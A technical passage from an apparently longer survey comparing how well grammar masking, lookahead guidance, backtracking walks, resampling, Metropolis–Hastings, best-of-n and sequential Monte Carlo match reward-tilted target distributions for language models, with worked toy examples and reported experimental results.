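It is best to change one setting at a time. In Nie and colleagues' tests with a limited number of 1s, the TV of local masking rises from 0.670 at length 20 to 0.836 at length 24, but the base model's probability of a 1 also rises, from 0.62 to 0.68. In three of their settings, that probability stays at 0.68 and the limit on 1s stays at half the length. The TV is then 0.836 at length 24, 0.851 at length 26 and 0.864 at length 28, so length alone has a much smaller effect.

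## What local masking and token-by-token guidance get wrong

In the 17-string task, both 0 and 1 can begin a valid string, so local masking leaves the base model's even split for the first symbol unchanged. After a 0, the mask forces four more 0s. The sampler therefore produces 00000 with probability 1/2 instead of the target 1/17, and each of the 16 strings that start with 1 with probability 1/32. Masking removes every invalid string, but it only reduces the TV from about 0.47 for the base model to 1/2 − 1/17 = 15/34, or about 0.44.

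All 15 invalid strings start with 0, and masking moves their entire probability to 00000. Rejection sampling would start again after an invalid string, spreading that probability over all 17 valid strings. The error grows with string length. At length 20, masking still produces the all-0 string half the time, about 262,000 times too often.

Park and colleagues described this distortion in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, and Rohatgi and colleagues also credit a 2023 paper by Lew and colleagues on steering language models with sequential Monte Carlo.

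### When masking is exact

The target weights each allowed token by its base probability times its value, while masking uses the base probability alone. After rescaling, the two agree only if every allowed token has the same value. Nie and colleagues and *Attention Meets Reachability* both prove this. Whole texts follow the target only if this condition holds at every prefix the sampler can reach.

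Z is a poor guide to the size of the masking error. Masking is exact in Rohatgi and colleagues' task with the forbidden letter c, even though the shared value is tiny and the base model writes a valid string of 100 letters only about twice in 10¹⁸ attempts. In the 17-string task, masking does badly even though more than half of the base model's strings are valid.

In the 17-string task, the values differ because the two first symbols have different numbers of valid completions. *Attention Meets Reachability* gives an example in which each first token has just one. The valid texts are "a" and "ba", and the base model starts with a 60% of the time and with b 40% of the time. It stops after a with probability 0.1, but follows b with a only with probability 0.01, after which it always stops. The target probability of starting with b is

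0.4 · 0.01 / (0.6 · 0.1 + 0.4 · 0.01) = 0.0625

and masking leaves it at 0.4. The grammar alone gives no sign of this error, which comes entirely from the base model's habits.

*Attention Meets Reachability* also shows that the reverse KL at a single step is at most the logarithm of the largest value divided by the smallest. This bound can be loose. It gives log 10, or 2.3, in the example with two texts, where the reverse KL is 0.47. Nie and colleagues derive an exact expression for the forward KL of one step:

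forward KL = average of log(value / mean value) over tokens from the target

The mean value is the average over tokens the masked sampler draws. For the first symbol of the 17 strings, the mean is 17/32 and the forward KL is 0.47. All later steps are exact, so the forward KL for whole strings is also 0.47.

### Long brackets and false errors

With a small artificial base model, Nie and colleagues found that masking on the 988 balanced bracket strings produced outputs that were, on average, too long and too deeply nested. The average length was 5.85 instead of 2.77, and the average nesting depth was 1.72 instead of 1.09.

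If the brackets are already balanced, stopping has a value of 1. Opening another bracket has a lower value, because the base model may then fail to balance the string within the limits. Masking assigns both choices a value of 1, so the model opens too many brackets, which the mask later forces it to close.

The researchers also computed the masking error for Qwen3-8B on their five sets of JSON records, without drawing any texts:

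| Valid strings | TV of masking |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.188 |
| 4 | 0.421 |
| 18 | 0.174 |
| 24 | 0.681 |
| 2,000 | 0.244 |

The number of valid strings does not predict how much masking's output differs from the target. In the task with three strings, masking produces the status "error" 27% of the time instead of 9%. In the task with four strings, it produces records of type b 43.8% of the time instead of 1.7%. If a single token settles the type, Qwen3-8B must be about 45 times less likely to finish a valid record after choosing b. In the task with 24 strings, masking changes which record is the most common.

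Many systems combine masking with speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. This speeds up generation without changing the large model's output distribution. Nie and colleagues prove that if the large model's probabilities are masked, the combined system samples from the same distribution as ordinary masking, so it has the same masking error. In 33 tests with four families of language model, the measured distributions differed from this prediction by a TV of at most 0.007.

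### From one-step lookahead to exact values

A sampler can correct the error by estimating the value of each allowed token. The simplest estimate looks one step ahead and adds up the probabilities of the tokens that would be allowed next. In the 17-string task, a first 0 then gets a value of 1/2, because only another 0 may follow, and a first 1 gets a value of 1. The probability of 00000 falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Looking k steps ahead gives

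probability of 00000 = 1/(2ᵏ + 1)

which is 1/5 for two steps, 1/9 for three and the correct 1/17 for four. A short lookahead overestimates the value of a token whose difficulties come later.

Proper one-step lookahead needs a new call to the language model for each candidate token. Nie and colleagues also tried a cheaper version that reuses the probabilities from before the candidate was added. Their most accurate estimates short of an exact calculation came from rollouts, which complete the text several times with the base model and count the valid results. On the 988 bracket strings, they found:

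| Value estimate | TV | Extra model calls per position |
|---|---|---|
| None (masking) | 0.418 | 0 |
| One-step lookahead, reused probabilities | 0.359 | 0 |
| One-step lookahead, new probabilities | 0.290 | 1.4 |
| 1 rollout per token | 0.150 | 10.8 |
| 4 rollouts per token | 0.047 | 43.2 |
| 8 rollouts per token | 0.018 | 86.4 |
| Exact recursion | 0.014 | 0, after a calculation in advance |

With eight rollouts, the TV is close to that of an exact sampler with the same number of draws. But 86 extra calls per position would be far too slow for most uses. Rollouts can also miss rare completions. In the 17-string task, eight rollouts from a first 0 all fail with probability (15/16)⁸, or about 60%. If the sampler stores the resulting estimate of zero, it will never produce 00000, which makes its forward KL infinite.

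The low-compute lookahead helped on only one of four sets of JSON records, tested with a small artificial base model. It reduced the TV from 0.247 to 0.008 on the task with four strings but slightly increased it on the other three, for example from 0.843 to 0.880 on the task with 24 strings. The researchers attribute this to the reused probabilities, which can be badly wrong when one token changes everything that may follow.

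They also prove a bound on the error at a single step. If every value estimate is within δ of the truth, then

TV ≤ δ / (mean value − δ)

as long as δ is below the mean value. When valid completions are rare, a small absolute error can therefore matter a great deal. The bound gives no useful guarantee for any of the rollout estimates. Nie and colleagues describe it as non-trivial from 16 rollouts upward, but it comes to 11.1 with 16 rollouts and 1.06 with 64, and a TV can never exceed 1. They prove a better-behaved bound for relative errors. If every estimate is within a fraction ε of the true value, the TV at that step is at most ε/(1 − ε), however small the values are.

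Even exact values do not help if the sampler uses them to pick the best tokens instead of drawing tokens at random. Beam search extends a fixed number of partial texts and keeps those with the highest values. Rohatgi and colleagues give a counterexample that uses strings of uniform bits, here of length 20. A string that starts with 0 has a reward of 1 if its last ten bits are all 0, and 0 otherwise. Every string that starts with 1 has a reward of 1/512. With the reward as the tilt, a first bit of 1 has a value of 1/512 and a first bit of 0 has a value of 1/1,024. Beam search with up to 512 partial texts therefore discards every prefix that starts with 0 and ends with a reward of 1/512. A sampler that follows the target gets an average reward above 1/3.

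### Small errors that add up

Even a small error in a learned value function can distort long texts. In Rohatgi and colleagues' example with the forbidden letter c, where the estimated value is too high by a factor of 1 + ε after every a, the sampler writes a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε) at every step. The letters are independent, so we can add up the forward KL over H steps:

forward KL = (H/2) · log((2 + ε)² / (4(1 + ε)))

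With an error of 10%, the distances grow as follows:

| Length | Forward KL | TV |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 11 | 0.98 |

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the total variation distance grows at least in proportion to ε√H until it nears its maximum. A network whose estimates are never off by more than 10% can therefore produce a distribution over long texts that is almost entirely wrong.

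The error accumulates because the estimates are inconsistent with one another. A true value function satisfies the averaging rule from the introduction, under which the value of a prefix is the average of the values one token later. With this rule, when we multiply the guided sampler's next-token probabilities together, each denominator cancels the value from the step before, and only the values at the two ends of the text remain. The estimates in this example break the rule. They add value after an a, but the extra value disappears if the next letter is b, so the cancellation leaves a small error at every step.

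If the estimates are exact values for some other tilt, the averaging rule holds, the errors do not accumulate, and guidance samples exactly from a slightly wrong target. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest this is one reason value functions derived implicitly from a model's probabilities seem to guide generation better than networks trained directly to predict the tilt. Regression training does not enforce the rule.

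### A value that comes one step late

A second example from Rohatgi and colleagues uses the uniform bits again, with a tilt of e^(number of 1s). The estimated value of a prefix is the true value of that prefix without its last bit. This estimate is off by at most a factor of 1.86, but it is the same for both candidates for the next bit. Guidance therefore leaves the sampler identical to the base model, with its reverse KL of 0.12 nats per bit.

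The estimates still contain all the information needed to do better. They show whether the previous bit was a good choice, but a sampler that only adds symbols can't change it.

### A walk that can delete tokens

Rohatgi and colleagues' remedy is the backtracking chain mentioned in the introduction. It generalises a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989 for drawing solutions to constraint problems with the help of approximate counts. Write V(s) for the estimated value of a prefix s. At each step, the walk chooses between these moves with probabilities proportional to their weights:

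- add token t, with weight p(t | s) · V(s + t)
- delete the last token, with weight V(s)

The walk cannot delete anything from the empty prefix, and deletion is its only move from a complete text. In the version with a proven guarantee, the walk also stays where it is half the time, because otherwise it would always alternate between odd and even lengths.

To see where the walk settles, suppose it visits each prefix s with a frequency proportional to p(s) times the total weight of the moves from s. Moves from s to s + t then occur at a rate proportional to

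p(s) · p(t | s) · V(s + t) = p(s + t) · V(s + t)

which is also the rate of the deletions that lead back. The two flows balance for every pair of neighbouring prefixes, so the frequencies stay the same over time. A complete text y has only one move, with weight V(y), so its frequency is proportional to p(y) · V(y). If the sampler uses the true tilt for complete texts, this is the target, up to a constant. The estimates for unfinished texts have dropped out.

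The 17-string task shows this with very crude estimates that, like masking, give a value of 1 to every prefix that can still become valid. From the prefix 0, the walk can add a 0 with weight 1/2 or delete with weight 1, so it deletes two times in three. From the prefix 1, it can add either symbol with weight 1/2 each, so it deletes only half the time. In the long run, it visits all 17 complete strings equally often. Masking with the same estimates has a TV of 0.44.

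Errors at unfinished texts still affect how long the walk takes. If every estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a number of steps proportional to

H² · (1 + ε)⁴ · log(1/δ)

apart from further logarithmic factors, brings the distribution of the complete texts to within a TV of δ of the target. In the example with the late value, taking ε as 1 multiplies the number of steps by at most 16, however long the text is.

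The walk may end at an unfinished text, in which case it must start again. With exact values, it spends only one step in 2H at complete texts in the long run. With about H restarts, the total number of steps grows as H³. Making the walk stay longer at complete texts reduces this to H². Ordinary guidance takes H steps, and rejection sampling can take exponentially many.

This guarantee requires the true tilt at the end and a limit on the error at every prefix. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a weaker result that needs neither. It limits only the average ratio between estimated and true values, in both directions, over prefixes drawn from the target. After a number of steps that grows as H⁵, at most a share δ of the target's probability lies on texts that the sampler produces more than

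48H(1 + ε)²/δ

times too rarely. For a length of 100, with ε and δ both 0.1, this factor is about 58,000. The result rules out an exponential loss of coverage, but it does not promise a distribution close to the target.

Ordinary training does not guarantee even this weaker condition, because the network learns from the base model's texts. It can have a tiny average error on those texts and still be badly wrong on prefixes that are common only under the target. In one of Rohatgi and colleagues' constructions, the average error over the base model's texts shrinks exponentially with length, but the estimates contain no information about a string that holds at least half of the target's probability, so a sampler cannot use them to find it.

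### Results with trained value functions

In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stopped the walk at the first complete text to save time. They acknowledge that this can bias the output, because the guarantee concerns where the walk is after a long time. With exact values and texts of fixed length, the first complete text follows the target. With masking's values on the 17 strings, it is 00000 with probability 5/36, or about 0.14. This is much better than masking's 0.5 but more than twice the correct 0.059, so stopping early brings back some of the error the walk was designed to remove.

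The experiments on the three-letter task used a small network for each prefix length, trained on 500, 1,000 or 10,000 strings from the base model. They covered lengths from 5 to 10, with ten repeats of each experiment. The walk did better than the other sampler on KL divergence, by a margin that grew with length. With many training strings, the number of steps grew roughly with the square of the length, as the theory predicts, but with few training strings it could grow much faster. Only 1.7% of the base model's strings are valid at length 10, so a training set of 500 contains about nine valid strings.

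The parity task recreates the late-value problem with a network that has to learn. The text consists of blocks of four or five bits. The base model chooses all but the last bit of each block at random, then sets the last bit to 1 if the block so far contains an odd number of 1s and to 0 otherwise. A text is valid only if every block ends in 0, so the sampler has to make the number of 1s even by the second-to-last bit.

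A network quickly learns that a block ending in 1 is bad. Until it also learns the parity one bit earlier, guidance makes the wrong choice in half of the blocks. With ten blocks, guidance then produces a valid text once in 1,024 attempts, which is no better than rejection sampling. The walk can detect a bad block once the block is complete, then backtrack by deleting tokens.

Rohatgi and colleagues tested texts of 32 to 50 bits and saved the networks at nine or ten stages of training. After the earliest stages, the walk found valid texts faster than guidance did, and its advantage grew with the number and size of the blocks. The advantage came from the period when the networks had learned the block endings but not yet the parities. The researchers measured the time to a valid text but not how closely the walk's distribution matched the target.

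### Corrections published in 2026

In recent work, Özgü and colleagues try to correct masking without the extra steps of a walk by training a small model to predict whether the finished text will be valid. Its inputs are the candidate token, the parser's position in the grammar and the parser's progress through the current word. Masking software already tracks the last two. The sampler multiplies each masked probability by the prediction. Training takes 1,000 unconstrained texts per grammar, each labelled as valid or invalid.

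Özgü and colleagues tested this correction with Mistral-7B-Instruct on 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers and on four database queries. A version based on logistic regression had a lower forward KL than masking on 12 of the 14 grammars, averaging about 0.04 compared with 0.16, and on three of the four queries. It was also faster, taking 2.5 seconds per text instead of 3.0. The researchers think masking is slower because its poor choices lead to longer texts, which would fit the overlong bracket strings.

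The same experiments included the correction that Park and colleagues proposed in 2024, which records the dead ends it reaches and lowers the values of the prefixes that led to them. In the 17-string task, one visit to 00000 is enough to learn every value exactly. However, the method had a lower KL than masking on only three of the 14 grammars. Özgü and colleagues limited it to 100 samples per grammar because it was slow, so it may not have converged.

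Their KL measurements can miss texts that masking produces far too often. The researchers drew 1,000 texts from Mistral, kept the valid ones, and rescaled both the target and the sampler to this set. An overproduced text may be so rare under the base model that it never enters the set. In the 17-string constraint at length 20, a thousand draws from the base model would almost certainly not include the string of 0s. Masking gives all the other valid strings equal probability, so its measured KL would be zero, although its true TV is about 0.5. The reported improvements apply to the relative frequencies of texts that Mistral writes fairly often.

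Nie and colleagues tested their learned correction against exact targets. Using a small artificial base model, they trained a small network on the exact values from three sets of JSON records and applied it to a fourth. Where the possible continuations were symmetrical, the sampler used one-step lookahead instead of the network. The average TV was 0.326, compared with 0.584 for masking and 0.565 for lookahead alone. With Qwen3-8B and a larger collection of record formats, the gain nearly disappeared. On eight formats not used to train the network, the average TV fell only from 0.547 to 0.525.

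They also added exact values to a system for speculative decoding with Qwen3-8B. Over the four smaller JSON tasks, the average TV fell from 0.350 to 0.017, while speed fell from 92 to 81 tokens per second. An earlier version had a TV of 0.088 even with exact values. The known target helped the researchers find the fault, which would have left every output valid. That version drew its own token from the target, accepted the small model's proposal only if the two matched, and otherwise drew again from the target. Tokens that the small model favoured were more likely to match, so they came out too often. If the target splits evenly between two tokens and the small model proposes one of them 90% of the time, this rule produces that token 70% of the time.

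Fine-tuning can also make a model work better under a mask. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on their own masked outputs. The reward combined how likely the original model was to write the output and how well that model could reconstruct the input from the output. On translation into written sign language, classification of scientific papers and recognition of names, scores were on average 9.8 points higher than with masking that always takes the most likely token. The scores measure agreement with reference answers, and the reward deliberately favours informative outputs over merely probable ones, so a higher score does not mean that the model's output distribution is closer to the original model's distribution over valid texts.

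## What resampling, best-of-n and Markov chain methods get wrong

Masking and token-by-token guidance generate each text once, so extra computing time doesn't reduce their errors. Importance resampling, sequential Monte Carlo and Metropolis–Hastings use further draws to correct the first ones. Their output approaches the target as the number of draws grows, if the proposal can produce every text in the target. Some error remains with any finite number of draws, and we can compute it on a small task. But with a graded reward, best-of-n eventually moves away from the target as n grows. We calculated the figures below for the 17 strings and similar small examples directly from the definitions; they are not published measurements.

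### Importance resampling on the 17 strings

Suppose we use local masking as the proposal. Each string's weight is its base probability divided by its proposal probability. This is (1/32)/(1/2) = 1/16 for 00000 and 1 for each of the other 16 strings.

We draw n masked strings and return one of them, chosen in proportion to its weight. If K of the draws are 00000, we return that string with probability

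(K/16) / (K/16 + n − K) = K / (16n − 15K)

K follows a binomial distribution with probability 1/2, so overall

P(00000) = Σ C(n, K) · (1/2)ⁿ · K / (16n − 15K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K of the n draws. With two draws, we get one string of each kind half the time, and the weights then give 00000 a probability of 1/17, which is exactly right. A quarter of the time both draws are 00000 and there is nothing else to return. The total is 1/34 + 1/4, or 0.279. The target is 0.059, so most of the remaining error comes from the case in which all the draws have the same fault.

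Four draws reduce P(00000) to 0.129, and eight reduce it to 0.078. For large n, the error is about 0.098/n, so halving it takes twice as many draws. Since the 16 other strings stay equally likely, the error in P(00000) equals the total variation distance from the target.

### Metropolis–Hastings with the same proposals

Metropolis–Hastings uses the masked strings one at a time. It keeps a current string x, proposes a new string y, and moves to y with probability min(1, weight(y)/weight(x)). It always accepts a move from 00000 to a string that starts with 1, and accepts the reverse move with probability 1/16. Masking proposes 00000 half the time and a string that starts with 1 the other half, so the chain leaves 00000 with probability 1/2 per step and returns with probability 1/32.

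Only these two groups of strings matter. If aₖ is the probability of 00000 after k steps, then

aₖ₊₁ = aₖ/2 + (1 − aₖ)/32 = 1/32 + (15/32) · aₖ

The value that stays the same from one step to the next is 1/17, which is the target. Subtracting it from both sides shows that each step multiplies the error by 15/32. The chain starts from a masked string with an error of 15/34, or 0.441, and after five steps the error is about 0.01. For the same number of masked strings, the two methods give these probabilities of 00000:

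| Strings drawn | Importance resampling | Metropolis–Hastings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.279 | 0.266 |
| 4 | 0.129 | 0.104 |
| 8 | 0.078 | 0.061 |
| 16 | 0.066 | 0.059 |

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues write that a chain of this kind reduces to importance resampling. The two methods have the same limit, but their outputs differ at every budget above one draw.

The chain's speed depends on the text that the proposal underproduces most. Let M be the largest ratio of target to proposal probability. From any current text, the next text is y with probability at least target(y)/M, so each step removes at least a share 1/M of the error. With the masked proposal, M is 32/17, the ratio for strings that start with 1. The unmasked base model has the same M, since its ratio is 1/Z for every valid string. Masking the proposal therefore ensures that every output is valid but does not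 make this chain converge faster.

### A Markov chain for grammars

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues built their sampler on this idea in 2025. It starts from a masked text, cuts the text at some position, and uses masking to write a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the result with a Metropolis–Hastings step. They tried three rules for choosing the cut. Uniform picks any position with equal probability, Priority favours positions where the model is uncertain about the next token, and Restart discards the whole text every time.

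They prove that the total variation (TV) distance from the target never rises from one step to the next, and that it goes to zero as long as the rule sometimes cuts at the beginning. The distance never rises because a step leaves the target unchanged, and applying the same random step to two distributions cannot increase the TV distance between them. The proof gives no convergence rate, so users cannot work out from it how many steps to run.

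The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 36 problems: 15 on string and integer expressions, 15 on bit-vector formulas and six on parse trees for English sentences. Each chain ran for one to ten steps, with 100 runs per setting. After ten steps, the KL divergence had fallen by these factors, averaged geometrically over the problems:

| Rule for cutting | Compared with masking | Compared with Park and colleagues' correction |
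|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.11 | 3.99 |
| Priority | 2.42 | 5.08 |
| Restart | 5.07 | 8.70 |

The researchers estimated the reference distribution by pooling samples from the methods they were testing, so these factors do not apply to the true distance from the target.

They found it notable that Restart did best, because its proposals keep nothing from the current text. One possible explanation comes from the 17 strings, where the error is entirely in the first symbol and only a cut at the beginning can change it. Uniform chooses that cut from six with probability 1/6, so each step multiplies the error by 175/192, compared with 15/32 for Restart. After ten steps, the TV is 0.175 for Uniform and 0.0002 for Restart. Priority has no advantage over Uniform in this task, because the base model is equally uncertain about every symbol. Restart should have the same advantage over Uniform in a grammar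 if masking makes its worst mistakes early there.

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues also tested the samples as starting inputs for a fuzzer, a program that looks for bugs by feeding varied inputs to other software. The fuzzer started from 100 generated files and ran for an hour. On the database engine SQLite, it reached 33.7% of the code's branches with files from Priority and 28.3% with files from masking. Restart reached 32.4%, the lowest of the three rules, although its samples had the lowest KL divergence. Samples closer to the target are therefore not always more useful for a particular job, and a fuzzer may benefit more from variants of one file than from faithful samples.

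The paper lists nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9, which excludes unlikely tokens. If the proposals use this setting, some valid texts can never appear, and the chain cannot converge to the full target however long it runs.

### Best-of-n

The best of n draws has reward r with probability F(r)ⁿ − G(r)ⁿ, by the formula from the scoring section. Here F(r) is the probability that a single draw has reward at most r, and G(r) is the probability that its reward is below r. F(r)ⁿ is the probability that no draw exceeds r, and subtracting G(r)ⁿ removes the cases in which every draw is below r.

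With a 0/1 reward, best-of-n returns a valid text with probability 1 − (1 − v)ⁿ, where v is the probability that a single draw from the base model is valid. When several draws are valid, the method picks one at random, so valid texts keep their relative probabilities under the base model. When best-of-n succeeds, its output therefore follows the target distribution. This no longer holds if the method breaks ties in some other way, such as returning the most probable valid text.

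Best-of-n's only error comes from the chance that no draw is valid. In the 17-string task, this gives a total variation (TV) distance of (15/32)ⁿ, or 0.0023 with eight draws. Importance resampling from masked proposals has a TV of 0.019 with eight draws. The Metropolis–Hastings chain's error is exactly 16/17 of best-of-n's for any number of draws. Best-of-n, the simplest method, does well here because valid strings are common. If Z were one in a million, eight draws from the base model would nearly always contain no valid string.

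Graded rewards break the match. Take the three-bit strings again, with the number of 1s as the reward and a tilt that doubles with each additional 1. The probabilities of each number of 1s are:

| Number of 1s | Target | Best of 2 | Best of 4 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.037 | 0.016 | 0.0002 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 | 0.222 | 0.234 | 0.062 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.444 | 0.516 | 0.524 | 0.262 |
| 3 | 0.296 | 0.234 | 0.414 | 0.737 |

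The total variation distance falls from 0.241 with one draw to 0.083 with two, then rises to 0.197 with four and 0.441 with ten. As n grows, the probability of outputting 111 approaches 1.

Choosing a different β would not fix this. Dividing the best-of-2 probability of a string by its base probability gives F(r) + G(r), which is 1/8, 5/8, 11/8 and 15/8 for zero to three 1s. Each additional 1 multiplies this weight by 5, then 2.2, then 1.36, while an exponential tilt multiplies it by the same number each time. More generally, best-of-n depends only on the order of the rewards. Raising the reward of 111 from 3 to 100 would change the target greatly but leave best-of-n unchanged.

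Soft best-of-n corrects this by choosing among the draws in proportion to their tilts, so it is importance resampling with the base model as the proposal. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* cites a proof that the forward KL of soft best-of-n is at most of order 1/n. On the three-bit task, soft best-of-2 has a TV of 0.125, which is worse than ordinary best-of-2. With ten draws, the soft version's TV is about 0.03, compared with 0.441 for the ordinary version. Comparing the two only at a small n could therefore favour ordinary best-of-n, which does not converge to the target.

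Distance from the target may also be the wrong test for best-of-n. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge it by win rate, the probability that people or another judge prefer its output to a draw from the base model. They prove that best-of-n is optimal by this measure if the reward model usually ranks pairs of texts correctly and n is well chosen. If n is too large, best-of-n picks texts on which the reward model is wrong. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the rewards, not their size, which is an advantage in their setting because comparisons between texts reveal only an order.

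### What resampling midway adds

Methods that weigh only complete texts fail when there are many places where a text can go wrong. Suppose a valid text has 20 blocks, each of which is one of the 17 strings. Under the target, 30% of texts have no 00000 block. Masking produces such a text only about one time in a million, because each block starts with a 1 only half the time. M is now (32/17)²⁰, or about 312,000. If we draw eight masked texts and choose one by weight, the TV is at least 0.96.

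Sequential Monte Carlo extends all eight partial texts, usually called particles, by one block, resamples them by weight, and repeats. In this task, the blocks of the final text are independent, and each is 00000 with probability 0.078, the same as in importance resampling with eight draws. The TV for the whole text is 0.14. Both methods generate the same number of blocks, but sequential Monte Carlo corrects each block before the errors multiply.

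When to resample also matters. Within a block, the weight of 1/16 arrives in stages. The mask excludes half of the base model's probability after 0, again after 00, and so on, so a particle that starts with 0 loses a factor of 2 at each of four steps. If we resample after every symbol, a particle that starts with 1 competes at first with an advantage of only 2 instead of 16, and it may disappear before the rest of the advantage arrives. For a single 17-string block, the probability of 00000 is then:

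| Particles | Resampling after every symbol | Resampling at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.356 | 0.279 |
| 4 | 0.199 | 0.129 |

Resampling cannot restore the beginning of a text once it has discarded every copy. The problem is worst when the text looks poor for a long time and gets its reward only at the end.

Many programs resample only when the effective sample size is low. This size is 1 divided by the sum of the squared normalised weights, so it is N when N particles have equal weights and about 1 when a single weight dominates. With two particles and the common threshold of N/2, the program would never resample within a block that contained both kinds of string, so it would avoid the extra error in the first row.

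Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling for Quality*, distinguish two ways of weighting a partial text. A prefix-only weight uses the rewards and probabilities so far, while a lookahead weight also includes the value of what may follow, so that the particles represent the target's distribution over prefixes. They prove that the lookahead weight predicts the final weight with the smallest mean squared error. With exact lookahead values, the 17-string sampler can resample after every symbol and still match the column for resampling at the end. It does no better because the values affect only which particles survive, not which symbols masking proposes.

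Their practical algorithm resamples with prefix-only weights, then applies Metropolis–Hastings with lookahead to some of the duplicated particles. The two steps target different distributions, so adding particles won't necessarily bring the output closer to either one.

### How many particles are enough

Two papers from 2026 bound the number of particles needed when the value function is approximate. Both use the base model as the proposal.

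Zhu and Lu assume that the estimated value changes by at most a factor of L in one step, up or down. They also assume that each estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the average estimate one step later, weighted by the base model. This second condition measures how far the estimates break the averaging rule from the introduction. For a text of T steps, a TV of at most δ is guaranteed if the number of particles is at least

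L⁶ · T · (1 + ε)^(6(T−1)) / (2δ)

For 100 steps, with L = 2 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 32,000 particles if ε is zero, 12 million if ε is 0.01, and about 10²⁹ if ε is 0.1. It is useful only when ε is at most roughly 1/T. The first assumption also excludes hard constraints, since a forbidden token reduces the value to zero in one step.

Some growth of this kind is unavoidable. Zhu and Lu prove that any sampler using the same information needs a number of steps proportional to (1 + ε)^(2T/3) in the worst case to reach a TV of 1/3. With ε at 0.1 and 100 steps, that factor is about 575, so their lower bound is far below the number of steps they prove sufficient.

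Golowich and colleagues use conditions that allow for hard constraints and do not require good estimates at every prefix. Let C be the largest ratio of a target next-token probability to the base model's. Let D be a limit on the χ² divergence between the true distribution over beginnings and the one implied by the estimates. This divergence is the average ratio of the first distribution to the second over draws from the first, minus 1. For a text of H tokens and N particles,

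TV ≤ H · √(C · (D + 1) / N)

Rohatgi and colleagues' example shows how much the conditions matter. In it, the estimated value is 10% too high after every a. If we leave out the forbidden letter c, the base model and the target are both uniform over strings of a and b. The estimates break the averaging rule by at least 5% at each step, and for 100 letters and a TV of 0.1, Zhu and Lu's bound calls for more than 10¹⁵ particles. Because the estimates depend only on the last letter, D is just 0.002 at any text length, and Golowich and colleagues' bound calls for about one million particles.

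Both bounds cover the worst case, so they can be very loose. We can treat the masked sampler on the 17 strings as the base model and the weights of 1/16 and 1 as the tilt. With exact values, C is 32/17 and D is zero. The formula then requires 4,706 particles for a TV of 0.1, but the exact calculation shows that four are enough.

Even with a perfect value function, resampling adds noise at every step. Golowich and colleagues prove that sequential Monte Carlo can then need a number of particles proportional to √H, where H is the sequence length, while token-by-token guidance with the same values is exact with one particle. They suggest adding rejection at each step. Their version extends a randomly chosen particle by one token, keeps the result with a probability proportional to the ratio of the new value to the old one, and repeats until it has N particles. It needs only one particle when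 the values are exact. They also prove that if the values are wrong by a constant factor, any particle method that looks only one step ahead needs a number of particles at least proportional to log H / log log H.

To test whether C and D predict errors, they used their two-prompt task from the section on word constraints. They first kept the values exact and varied the pair of prompts, which changes C. Then they used the same prompt for the base model and the target and made the values less accurate. In both experiments, the sampling error closely followed an estimate of the relevant quantity. They used KL divergence in place of quantities that would have taken too many samples to estimate.

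Zhu and Lu also analyse Metropolis–Hastings with guided texts as proposals. At each step, the sampler draws a pool of candidates from the base model and picks one by estimated value. It records the pool's average value to calculate the acceptance probability exactly. When ε is of order 1/T, the number of proposed texts grows only with log(1/δ), whereas the particle bound grows with 1/δ. The same difference appears in the 17-string table, where resampling error falls in proportion to 1/n and the chain's error falls by a constant factor per step. The analysis allows for a small probability that the pools give poor averages, and each pool needs about T² candidates.

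### Power distributions and diffusion models

Several samplers from 2026 target a power distribution, in which each text y has probability proportional to p(y)^α, where p(y) is its probability under the base model and α is above 1. This is a reward-tilted target with tilt p(y)^(α−1), so texts that are already likely under the base model become more likely. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) points out that lowering the temperature gives a different distribution. Lowering the temperature raises each next-token probability to the same power and rescales.

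An example with three texts shows how low-temperature sampling differs from the target. Suppose the base model starts with a 60% of the time and then writes c or d with equal probability. Otherwise it writes b and then c. The texts "ac", "ad" and "bc" then have probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. With α = 2, the target gives "bc" a probability of 0.16/0.34, or 0.47. Low-temperature sampling squares and renormalizes the first-token probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4, so it produces "bc" only 31% of the time. It doesn't account for the split between c and d after a. If Metropolis–Hastings starts from a low-temperature sample and uses further ones as proposals, one step reduces the TV distance to the target from 0.163 to 0.056, and three steps reduce it to 0.007.

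*Sample Where You Struggle* describes a Markov chain sampler that writes a text in blocks. After each block, it picks a random earlier position and rewrites the text from there to the end of the block. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues note that earlier samplers of this kind, and a faster particle-based one, use the power distribution of the unfinished text as their intermediate target. In the example, that target gives b a probability of 0.31 after one token, but 0.47 of the finished texts should start with b, so later steps have to correct the difference.

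Most published results for these samplers are accuracy scores. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) reports that power sampling from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model raised its first-attempt accuracy by 10%. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues report 87.8% on the programming test HumanEval and 78.4% on the mathematics test MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B. These scores do not measure distance from the target, because a sampler that sharpens the distribution more or less than intended could also raise accuracy.

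Discrete diffusion models pose a similar problem. They start with every token hidden and reveal the text over several steps, so the value function applies to partly hidden texts instead of prefixes. Yadala Chanchu, Abdulsamad and Naesseth (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo*, found an error in an earlier algorithm that weights each particle by its new value without dividing by the old one. The values from successive steps then multiply instead of cancelling, and even unlimited particles would not correct the error. If we made the same mistake on the 17 strings with exact values, the factors for 00000 would be 1/16, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1, which multiply to 1/1,024. Every output would still be valid, but 00000 would have a probability of 1/16,385 instead of 1/17.

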